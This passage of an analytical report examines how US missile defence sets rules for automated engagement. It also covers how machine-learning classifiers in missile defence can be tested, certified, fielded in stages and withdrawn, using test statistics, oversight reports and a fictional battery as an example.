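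The exemptions depend on a weapon's purpose and supervision, not on the quality of its data. A battery whose classifier often mistakes jets for missiles can avoid the senior review as easily as one with an excellent classifier, although the directive's other requirements still apply. Those requirements take deception into account, and the 2012 version already listed jamming, spoofing and decoys among the causes of failure that could lead to an unintended engagement, as FAS noted at the time.

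#### The revision that President Trump ordered

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, required the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and to review it every year. The deadline fell on 3 September, eleven days before Guetlein spoke. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version, so the January 2023 text remains the public rule.

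The memorandum calls for AI systems that respect the chain of command and are "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. That definition gives little guidance for an interceptor that reaches its target in 15 seconds unless the new directive states how soon a person must be able to act.

Experts disagree about how much to change the Pentagon's definitions of autonomous weapons. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul, They Need an Update*, favours revising the existing definitions. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes that the definition include the software that fuses sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike, and treat it as a weapon system in its own right. The CSIS proposal fits the hazards of missile defence better. A battle management aid that only recommends shots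 can escape senior review because it counts as part of a semi-autonomous weapon, yet a false track or label from that software can determine what the crew approves.

#### Israel's rule for warnings

Gopalaswamy and Dant report that at Israel's Home Front Command, which warns civilians of attacks, a radar detection can trigger a public warning within seconds, with no person in the chain, because the authorities wrote the rules in advance and rehearsed them against thousands of real launches. Israel's rule ties one action to a specific kind of evidence, whereas the American directive sets conditions for developing and using a whole class of weapons. Guetlein's sliding scale also lacks this link between a specific action and the evidence required for it.

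The Israeli practice is a weaker model for launching interceptors than for sounding sirens, because a false launch can bring down an aircraft, whereas a false siren sends people to shelters. American crews also cannot rehearse against thousands of real intercontinental attacks.

### Questions for a written rule

A rule for changing the level of automation has to settle the following questions before an attack. The suggested answers are for the fictional battery that protects a city and its airport.

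| Question | Possible answer |
|---|---|
| Who may increase automation? | The regional commander or a named deputy; never the software alone |
| What evidence do they need? | Missile launches that two kinds of sensor confirm through separate computers |
| What if the crew cannot reach headquarters? | The crew may switch for ten minutes if its own radar detects several missiles heading for the city |
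| What may the system engage by itself? | Only objects that its own radar has measured moving faster than any aircraft |
| What does it do with an ambiguous track? | It keeps tracking the object and refers it to the crew |
| Who can stop it? | Any crew member, headquarters or the air traffic control liaison, with one command |
| When does the authority end? | After 30 minutes, unless the commander renews it |
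| How does everyone know the current mode? | Every console displays it, and each post confirms a change |
| What if an enemy causes or avoids the trigger? | Exercises include both cases, and commanders revise the trigger afterwards |
| Who can reconstruct the decision? | Recorders store the sensor data, the software version, the mode and every command |

It is difficult to choose when automatic authority should expire. If it lapses during a long attack, the battery slows down when speed matters most. If it continues too long after the last missile, returning aircraft face a system still authorised to fire automatically. Commanders could reduce the first danger with an alert five minutes before the authority ends, but a crew too busy to answer would lose automatic fire when it was most overloaded. Whoever writes the rule therefore has to name someone outside the battery who can renew the authority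 on the crew's behalf.

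## Testing the system and deciding whether to field it

Before commanders give a battery authority to fire, someone has to decide that it works well enough. The evidence can come from flight tests, recordings of real operations, simulation, running the new system alongside the existing one without acting on its output, and red-team exercises, in which a friendly team tries to defeat the system. These sources differ greatly in how many trials they provide and how closely those trials resemble a real attack.

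### How many clean trials a claim needs

Suppose engineers want to claim that a classifier mistakes fewer than 1 friendly aircraft in 10,000 for a missile, and that it has made no such mistake in testing. If the true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The engineers can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below *p* once a system with that rate would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of such a clean run:

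(1 − *p*)^*n* ≤ 0.05

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3 / *p*

The short form works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. A claim of 1 in 100 therefore takes about 300 clean trials, and a claim of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000. If one trial fails, the 1-in-10,000 claim takes about 47,000. The trials must also resemble real use, because 30,000 repeats of one easy flight would show almost nothing.

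Even 1 in 10,000 is a lenient target. In 2003, Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft while the coalition flew about 41,000 sorties, a rate of roughly 1 in 20,000, and the Pentagon treated it as a serious failure. The rate must have been higher among aircraft that came within a battery's range.

### The record of homeland intercept tests

By the end of 2023, the Ground-Based Interceptors that defend the United States had succeeded in 12 of 20 intercept tests, counting each test once. The Missile Defense Agency's *Ballistic Missile Defense Intercept Flight Test Record* (2021) reports 12 successful intercepts in 19 attempts from 1999 to August 2021, but its list of individual tests shows 11 successes and eight failures. The agency may have counted a 2019 test with two interceptors as two successes. The agency's *FTG-12 (Flight Test Ground-Based Midcourse Defense-12)* (2023) adds a success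 in December 2023, and there appears to have been no intercept test of this system since.

The next table shows how little such numbers can rule out. It uses the exact formula, because 3/*p* is inaccurate for large failure rates.

| Record | Successes | Highest failure rate still plausible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ground-Based Interceptors, all tests | 12 of 20 | 61% |
| Ground-Based Interceptors, last four tests | 4 of 4 | 53% |
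| THAAD, 2006 to 2019 | 16 of 16 | 17% |
| Next Generation Interceptor, if both full flight tests planned for 2029 succeed | 2 of 2 | 78% |
| Needed for a claim of 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 of 30,000 | 0.01% |

A system that failed one time in six would have a 5 per cent chance of matching THAAD's perfect test record.

Only two of the eight failures, a guidance error and a problem with sensor performance, happened at the stage where the interceptor had to act on what it detected. In three others, the kill vehicle did not separate from its booster. In the rest, a silo arm did not retract, a sensor's cooling malfunctioned, or a software configuration prevented the launch. Engineers therefore learned about hardware from most of the failures, but very little about how the system handles bad data.

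The early tests were also easy in ways that limit how useful their data are. According to CSIS, the first success, in 1999, relied on data from the test range instead of the system's own sensors. *Ground-Based Intercept (GBI) Intercept Tests* (Lewis and Grego, 2021) lists launch times and decoys for each test. The first seven interceptors all launched between 2:22 and 4:39 p.m. local time. Sunlight changes how warm and bright an object appears to an infrared sensor, so those tests gave little evidence of how the system would perform against an attack at night.

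Physicists and the MDA have disagreed for years about how realistic the flight tests are. A study by the American Physical Society said the tests were designed more to show off capabilities than to find out how the system would cope with harder conditions. In 2022, the American Institute of Physics reported that an MDA spokesperson had pointed to recent successes in "operationally realistic scenarios". The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, now largely agrees with the physicists. Since fiscal 2022 it has reported that the agency often plans a flight test around showing that one new feature works, not around the conditions of a real attack. Its view deserves a lot of weight because it also sees classified results. The MDA's approach has some logic, since engineers have to know that an interceptor works at all before they test it against jamming and decoys. But the programme has run only 20 intercept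 tests in 24 years, so it rarely gets to the harder ones.

Collins, the MDA's director, plans to offer tests at least every quarter. That would be a large improvement. GAO's *Missile Defense* (2020) found that the agency had completed only about a third of its planned flight tests each year from 2010 to 2019. But at four intercepts a year, 30,000 trials would still take 7,500 years. Flight tests can expose gross faults and supply measurements for checking simulations, but they can't support a claim about rare errors.

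### Combat records and silent running

Regional defences have much more experience. Aegis, THAAD and Patriot have all fired at real missiles in recent wars, and DOT&E calls the MDA's analysis of those events highly valuable for improving software and choosing what to test next.

Combat data are harder to score than test data. APS (2025), the American Physical Society's latest study of missile defence, cites an estimate that Israeli and American defences stopped 60 to 80 per cent of the missiles in an Iranian attack on Israeli air bases. The range is wide partly because some of the missiles that landed may have been too far from their targets to count. Independent evaluators also need access to combat data. DOT&E doesn't have the Army's data on Patriot's performance, so it cannot use what may be the best evidence about the weapon.

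Engineers can replay recorded data through a new classifier thousands of times, but a recording contains only the measurements that the old software directed the radar to take. If the new classifier would have pointed the radar at a different object, nobody knows what the radar would have measured there.

Silent running, in which the classifier labels live data but nobody acts on the labels, avoids some of these problems. If the fictional battery beside an airport observed 500 flights a day, it would collect 30,000 in 60 days, and air traffic records would later confirm what each aircraft was. No other method can test the claim about friendly aircraft on so many real flights so quickly.

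Most of the flights a battery records would be airliners with working transponders on familiar routes. If it observed 500 flights a day and 1 per cent gave no IFF reply, it would need more than 16 years to collect 30,000 silent flights. Engineers could delete the replies from recorded flights to test how the classifier treats silence, but this wouldn't test how it treats a damaged jet that is silent, losing height and off its usual route.

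The flights are not fully independent either. Suppose they fall into 200 combinations of route and aircraft type, and the classifier treats every flight in a combination alike. The 30,000 flights then count as only about 200 independent trials, which support a claim of 1.5 per cent.

Silent running also produces no evidence about whether the system would miss warheads, because none arrive in peacetime. It doesn't test how the crew would respond to the system's labels either, because the crew never sees them.

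### Simulation and the capacity to check it

A computer can simulate 30,000 flights overnight, but the results apply to real flights only if the simulation includes whatever makes the classifier fail. Suppose a classifier makes three errors in 30,000 simulated flights, a rate of 1 in 10,000. If 2 per cent of real flights have some feature that the simulation leaves out, and the classifier fails on a tenth of those, these failures alone produce an error rate of 1 in 500 across all real flights. Running more of the same simulations would reduce the statistical uncertainty in the 1 in 10,000 figure without correcting it.

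Engineers validate a simulation by comparing its predictions with real measurements. In a June 2025 test, for example, the Long Range Discrimination Radar tracked a target, and the data will help validate the radar's simulations, according to the Missile Defense Agency's *Long Range Discrimination Radar (LRDR) successfully tracks ballistic missile during test (FTX-26a)*. Once a simulation is validated, an official may accredit it, which means accepting it as good enough for a stated use.

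DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (March 2026) found serious gaps in this work. The Missile Defense Agency was getting its models accredited faster than before, but there was still no accredited model of Patriot. The simulations and tests had covered only a limited variety of countermeasures, jamming and large attacks. The agency had also been building a detailed simulation of the whole system, from sensors to interceptors, but withdrew the money in fiscal 2024. Without such a tool, DOT&E wrote, nobody can fully assess how effective the system is. Unrealistic threats and the lack of accredited models have been among the office's top five concerns in each of its last three annual reviews, as its chapter for fiscal 2024 confirms.

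GAO's *Missile Defense* (2024) criticised the MDA for testing the next interceptor with simulations that do not fully represent how crews will use it. DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources* describes a similar problem across the Pentagon, where some recent shipboard electronic warfare programmes had only two validated threat models to test against.

Ships and people are also in short supply. In December 2024, DOT&E rejected the MDA's test plan because it lacked the resources for future flight tests. Congress has since provided much of the money to replace two ageing ships that record missile tests, but the replacements will not be fully ready until fiscal 2030 and 2031.

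In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered large cuts to DOT&E. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) lists 89 authorised civilian posts before the order, 30 a month later and 45 by January 2026. CBS News put the starting figure at 118, perhaps because it counted differently. Posts in the group that covers space and strategic weapons fell from 14 to three, then rose to nine. The number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 to 173 in a year.

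GAO concluded that the staff cuts at DOT&E "constrain the depth and breadth of oversight", according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Some of the remaining staff now cover kinds of weapons they have no expertise in. DOT&E lists 22 missile defence test events in fiscal 2025, and its staff observed five of them. The office also says testing AI-enabled systems will take more people who understand software integration and data analysis.

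Advanced Object Classification, the radar upgrade in Alaska that may or may not use machine learning, shows why outside observers matter. Collins told Congress that it had been "a huge success" and that the MDA was arranging to install it at the other early warning radars. The public record includes only a flight test and a simulation study, with no error rates, and DOT&E observed neither. The upgrade may work very well, but nobody outside the programme can yet tell from that record.

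GAO has also asked the Pentagon to involve testers earlier. In December 2025, GAO made 13 recommendations, including testing in repeated cycles and using digital copies of weapons. The Pentagon accepted seven, partly accepted five and rejected one.

### Red teams look for the worst case

A red team searches for the input, fault or sequence of events that makes the system fail, which is closer to what an enemy would do than measuring average performance. One reproducible failure can disprove a claim of safety. A search that finds nothing is much weaker evidence that the system is safe, because the team may have had too little time or access.

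*Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Machine Learning Components* (2023), from Sandia National Laboratories, sets out a procedure for test teams. They examine the computers and data stores around the machine-learning component, how well it handles unfamiliar inputs, and how well it resists deliberate deception. They also check that the component performs the same inside the full system as it did alone. The procedure rates access to the training data, test data, source code and trained model as critical, and access to the documentation as of medium importance.

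Buyers therefore have to secure that access in the contract. In Janssens and Middeldorp's hypothetical radar purchase, the military asks for the details only after buying the system, and the manufacturer refuses, citing trade secrets. The Sandia procedure also requires the final report to state what the team could not assess and what risk this leaves. This is useful because readers could otherwise assume that an untested part had passed.

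DOT&E reports that nobody has rigorously tested the whole missile defence system's resistance to cyber-attack in realistic conditions. Some tests were scaled back because the MDA decided that certain elements could not be tested in their current configuration. According to APS, the scientific advisory panel JASON recommended years ago that outside groups receive full inside knowledge of the programme and challenge it as red teams.

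### Parnas, the Eastport group and realistic use

The computer scientist David Parnas made the best-known argument against trusting such a system. In 1985 he resigned from a panel advising President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, a planned shield against Soviet missiles, and explained why in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*. He argued that the designers could not know the enemy's missiles and decoys in advance, so they would have to base the software's specification on guesses. Large programs become reliable only after people have put them to real use and engineers have corrected the errors. The first real use of this program would be in a nuclear war, which would leave no time for corrections.

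Parnas also thought that testing could not establish that the software was reliable, because software that works at two test points may fail between them. Although a bridge that holds 20 tonnes will also hold 15, a program that correctly tracks 10 objects and 20 objects may still fail at 15.

The panel Parnas had left, known as the Eastport group, replied in December 1985 that the software was feasible with the right architecture. It accepted that the tightly centralised designs then under study would need software nobody could test properly. It instead proposed loosely coordinated battle stations, each able to fight largely alone, so that engineers could test a few and infer how hundreds would behave. Parnas answered that this inference works only if the stations are nearly independent, which they would not be if they shared data.

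Experience since then has partly supported both sides. Patriot, Aegis and THAAD have had the realistic use that Parnas demanded, at least against the kinds of missile they have met, and engineers have corrected them as a result. The Dhahran clock error fits the pattern he described, since only wartime use exposed it. The homeland defence has never had such use. The Eastport group's advice on architecture was sensible, but the US system has moved towards more data sharing. When an Aegis ship fires on another sensor's track, a test of the ship alone cannot show how the engagement will go.

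Learned components strengthen Parnas's case in one respect, because their training examples contain the same guesses about the enemy that he objected to in a specification, and nobody can find those guesses by reading the finished classifier. Parnas also rejected 1980s AI as a solution, because programs built by trial and error behaved unpredictably in cases their authors had not tried.

A classifier has a narrow task and a simple output, so engineers can test it separately on far more recorded inputs than anyone could have run in 1985. The Eastport group wanted parts of this kind. But if a hundred stations run the same trained network, they will all fail on the same inputs, and testing all hundred reveals no more of those failures than testing one. APS likewise points out that firing more interceptors does not help if they share a design flaw.

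Parnas seems right that nobody could justify complete trust in a national missile shield before its first real battle. But commanders deciding whether to field a classifier at one battery need only enough evidence to support a limited claim about what it will do there.

### An assurance case for one claim

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote assurance-case templates for Dstl, the British defence laboratory, including one for a learned sensor. Each case consists of claims, the evidence for them, and arguments for why the evidence is good enough. A claim with no support counts as an assumption.

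The templates also require engineers to list "defeaters", or reasons to doubt the case. Some defeaters rebut a claim directly, such as a recording of the classifier labelling a jet as a missile. Others undercut the evidence for a claim. For example, a perfect test score would prove much less if the test flights came from the same week as the training flights.

"The system is safe" is too vague to test. A testable claim for the fictional battery could be that, at this site, with the approved software and working equipment, the classifier will cause a launch at a friendly aircraft on fewer than 1 in 10 million flights. At 500 flights a day, that limit equals an average of one such launch about every 55 years. Four sub-claims support the claim.

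| Sub-claim | Evidence | Main defeater |
|---|---|---|
| Data: the examples cover the aircraft that fly here, including silent ones | Local flight records, labelled by a separate team | Very few examples of damaged jets |
| Model: it labels fewer than 1 friendly aircraft in 10,000 as a missile | 30,000 clean flights in silent running | Flights on the same route are not independent |
| Cross-checks: they stop at least 99 in 100 of those errors | Deliberately inserted false labels; a rule against firing at anything slow enough to be an aircraft | A track swap can give an aircraft a missile's label and its speed |
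| Crew (**weakest link**): they reject at least 9 in 10 of the errors that remain | False tracks inserted into exercises without warning | Patriot crews approved false tracks in 2003 and still fired on friendly aircraft too often in the 2006 test |

The three rates multiply to the required figure:

0.0001 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.0000001, or 1 in 10 million

The crew's sub-claim looks the easiest to test, since 29 trials without a failure support a failure rate below 1 in 10. But the crew sees only errors that have already passed the cross-checks, so the label, the speed and the display are all likely to agree, and it has about 20 seconds to catch them. If it caught only one in ten of these errors, the battery would fire at a friendly aircraft about once every six years.

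A cautious engineer would assume that the crew catches no errors and require the cross-checks to stop 999 in every 1,000. Proving that with natural errors would take 3,000 errors, which the battery would need 164 years to collect at a rate of one per 10,000 flights. Testers would have to insert false labels instead, and support the results with two physical facts: no friendly aircraft flies as fast as the missiles this battery defends against, and the radar measures speed without using the classifier. The main remaining danger would be the track swap, which engineers could reduce by having the radar measure the object's speed again just before launch.

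Bloomfield and colleagues add a monitor around the learned component, with separate guards for its environment, its health and its behaviour. At this battery, the guards could check that the site and the types of aircraft match the approved conditions, that the IFF equipment works, and that no label contradicts an object's measured speed. The templates use the example of an autonomous vehicle, which can collect data from thousands of ordinary journeys. A missile defence safety case will have much weaker evidence about enemy warheads, whatever template its engineers use.

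The battery needs a second case, showing that it will engage real missiles, because a battery that never fires would satisfy the first.

Official guidance leaves most of this work to the programme. The Pentagon's Manual 5000.101, from December 2024, covers operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, and Manual 5000.102 covers the validation of simulations for operational tests. Britain's JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, from November 2024, requires defence organisations to appoint senior officers responsible for AI. These are general documents, and none sets an acceptable failure rate for a missile defence classifier.

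### Accepting the remaining risk

Under MIL-STD-882E, the more serious a risk is, the more senior the person who accepts it must be. That person should see the combined risk from all known weaknesses. Before the *Gettysburg* shootdown, several people knew about separate weaknesses, but nobody assessed them together. The person who accepts the risk should not be the manager whose schedule depends on the decision.

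This matters more in missile defence than in most programmes. CBS News reports that by law no weapon can go into full production without DOT&E's sign-off. But in 2002 the defense secretary gave the MDA special authority to set its own milestones and deploy new capabilities as soon as the technology allowed. The Next Generation Interceptor is scheduled for its first two full flight tests in 2029 and for delivery in 2030, which leaves little time to fix a serious fault. Waiting also carries risk, because the existing system misses missiles and misidentifies aircraft too. Another 60 days of silent running adds little risk in peacetime but may add a lot during a war.

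Commanders can avoid an all-or-nothing choice by giving the classifier more authority in stages. For the fictional battery, the stages might be these.

| Stage | What the classifier may do | Evidence needed first |
|---|---|---|
| Silent | Record labels that nobody sees | Replays of recorded data; a red-team report |
| Advisory | Show its label beside the radar's own measurements | 60 clean days of silent running; a crew trained on its known errors |
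| Limited | Rank objects for the crew to approve | 3,000 inserted false labels, all stopped by the cross-checks |
| Automatic | Select targets within the commander's limits | Complete cases for mistaken launches and for missed missiles, reviewed by outsiders |

The approval should name the site, the software version, the types of missile and the equipment that must be working. Engineers should also write down the tests and pass marks before seeing any results. Janssens and Middeldorp recommend this kind of advance registration because a developer can otherwise adjust the data until the system passes. In their other hypothetical case, which involves no dishonesty, a company trains a detector only on fixed-wing drones, the buyer assumes that its accuracy applies to all drones, and the detector misses one with rotors.

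### Retesting, near misses and withdrawal

A retrained classifier starts with no operating record. Collins reports that the MDA delivered 15 rapid software updates to deployed Aegis ships in the past year, or about one every 24 days. If the battery's classifier changed that often, each version would classify about 12,000 flights before being replaced. That could support a claimed error rate of 1 in 4,000, but not 1 in 10,000.

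Engineers can recover some of the lost evidence by running the new version on every stored flight and examining each case where its label differs from the old version's. They need to withhold part of that data from the people who train the classifier, because a classifier that has learned from a test set will pass it. They should repeat the replay after changing a threshold, installing a new radar part or updating the radar's software, since any of these can alter the classifier's behaviour. The Sandia procedure also includes regular checks that incoming data still resemble the training data.

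Some updates cannot wait for 60 days of silent running. The corrected software was ready nine days before the Scud hit Dhahran. DOT&E accepts that THAAD needs rapid changes in response to real attacks but says those changes should still go through appropriate operational testing. One compromise is to install an urgent update after the replay, return the classifier to the advisory stage until it has a record, and keep the old version ready to reload.

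After fielding, near misses are the best source of warning. The crew should log every friendly aircraft that the classifier labels as a missile, even if a cross-check catches the error, and every label the crew overrides. At the rates in the assurance case, the battery would log one such error every 20 days on average but fire at a friendly aircraft only once in 55 years, so a change would show up in the log long before it caused an accident. If the true rate were still 1 in 10,000, five or more errors in 20 days would happen by chance only about 0.4 per cent of the time, so that count would be a reasonable trigger for withdrawing the classifier while engineers investigate. People have to be able to report errors without blame, or they will leave some out and the log will show fewer errors even as the system gets worse.

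The classifier should also lose authority, regardless of any count, if its IFF feed fails, the independent radar goes out of service, an enemy uses a type of missile that the tests did not cover, or the recorders stop working. During an attack, commanders may prefer to restrict it to fast objects, because switching it off completely could let missiles through. The crew has to practise regularly without it, since otherwise nobody will dare to withdraw it. The approval should expire after a fixed period, perhaps a year, so that someone has to look at the log and sign again.
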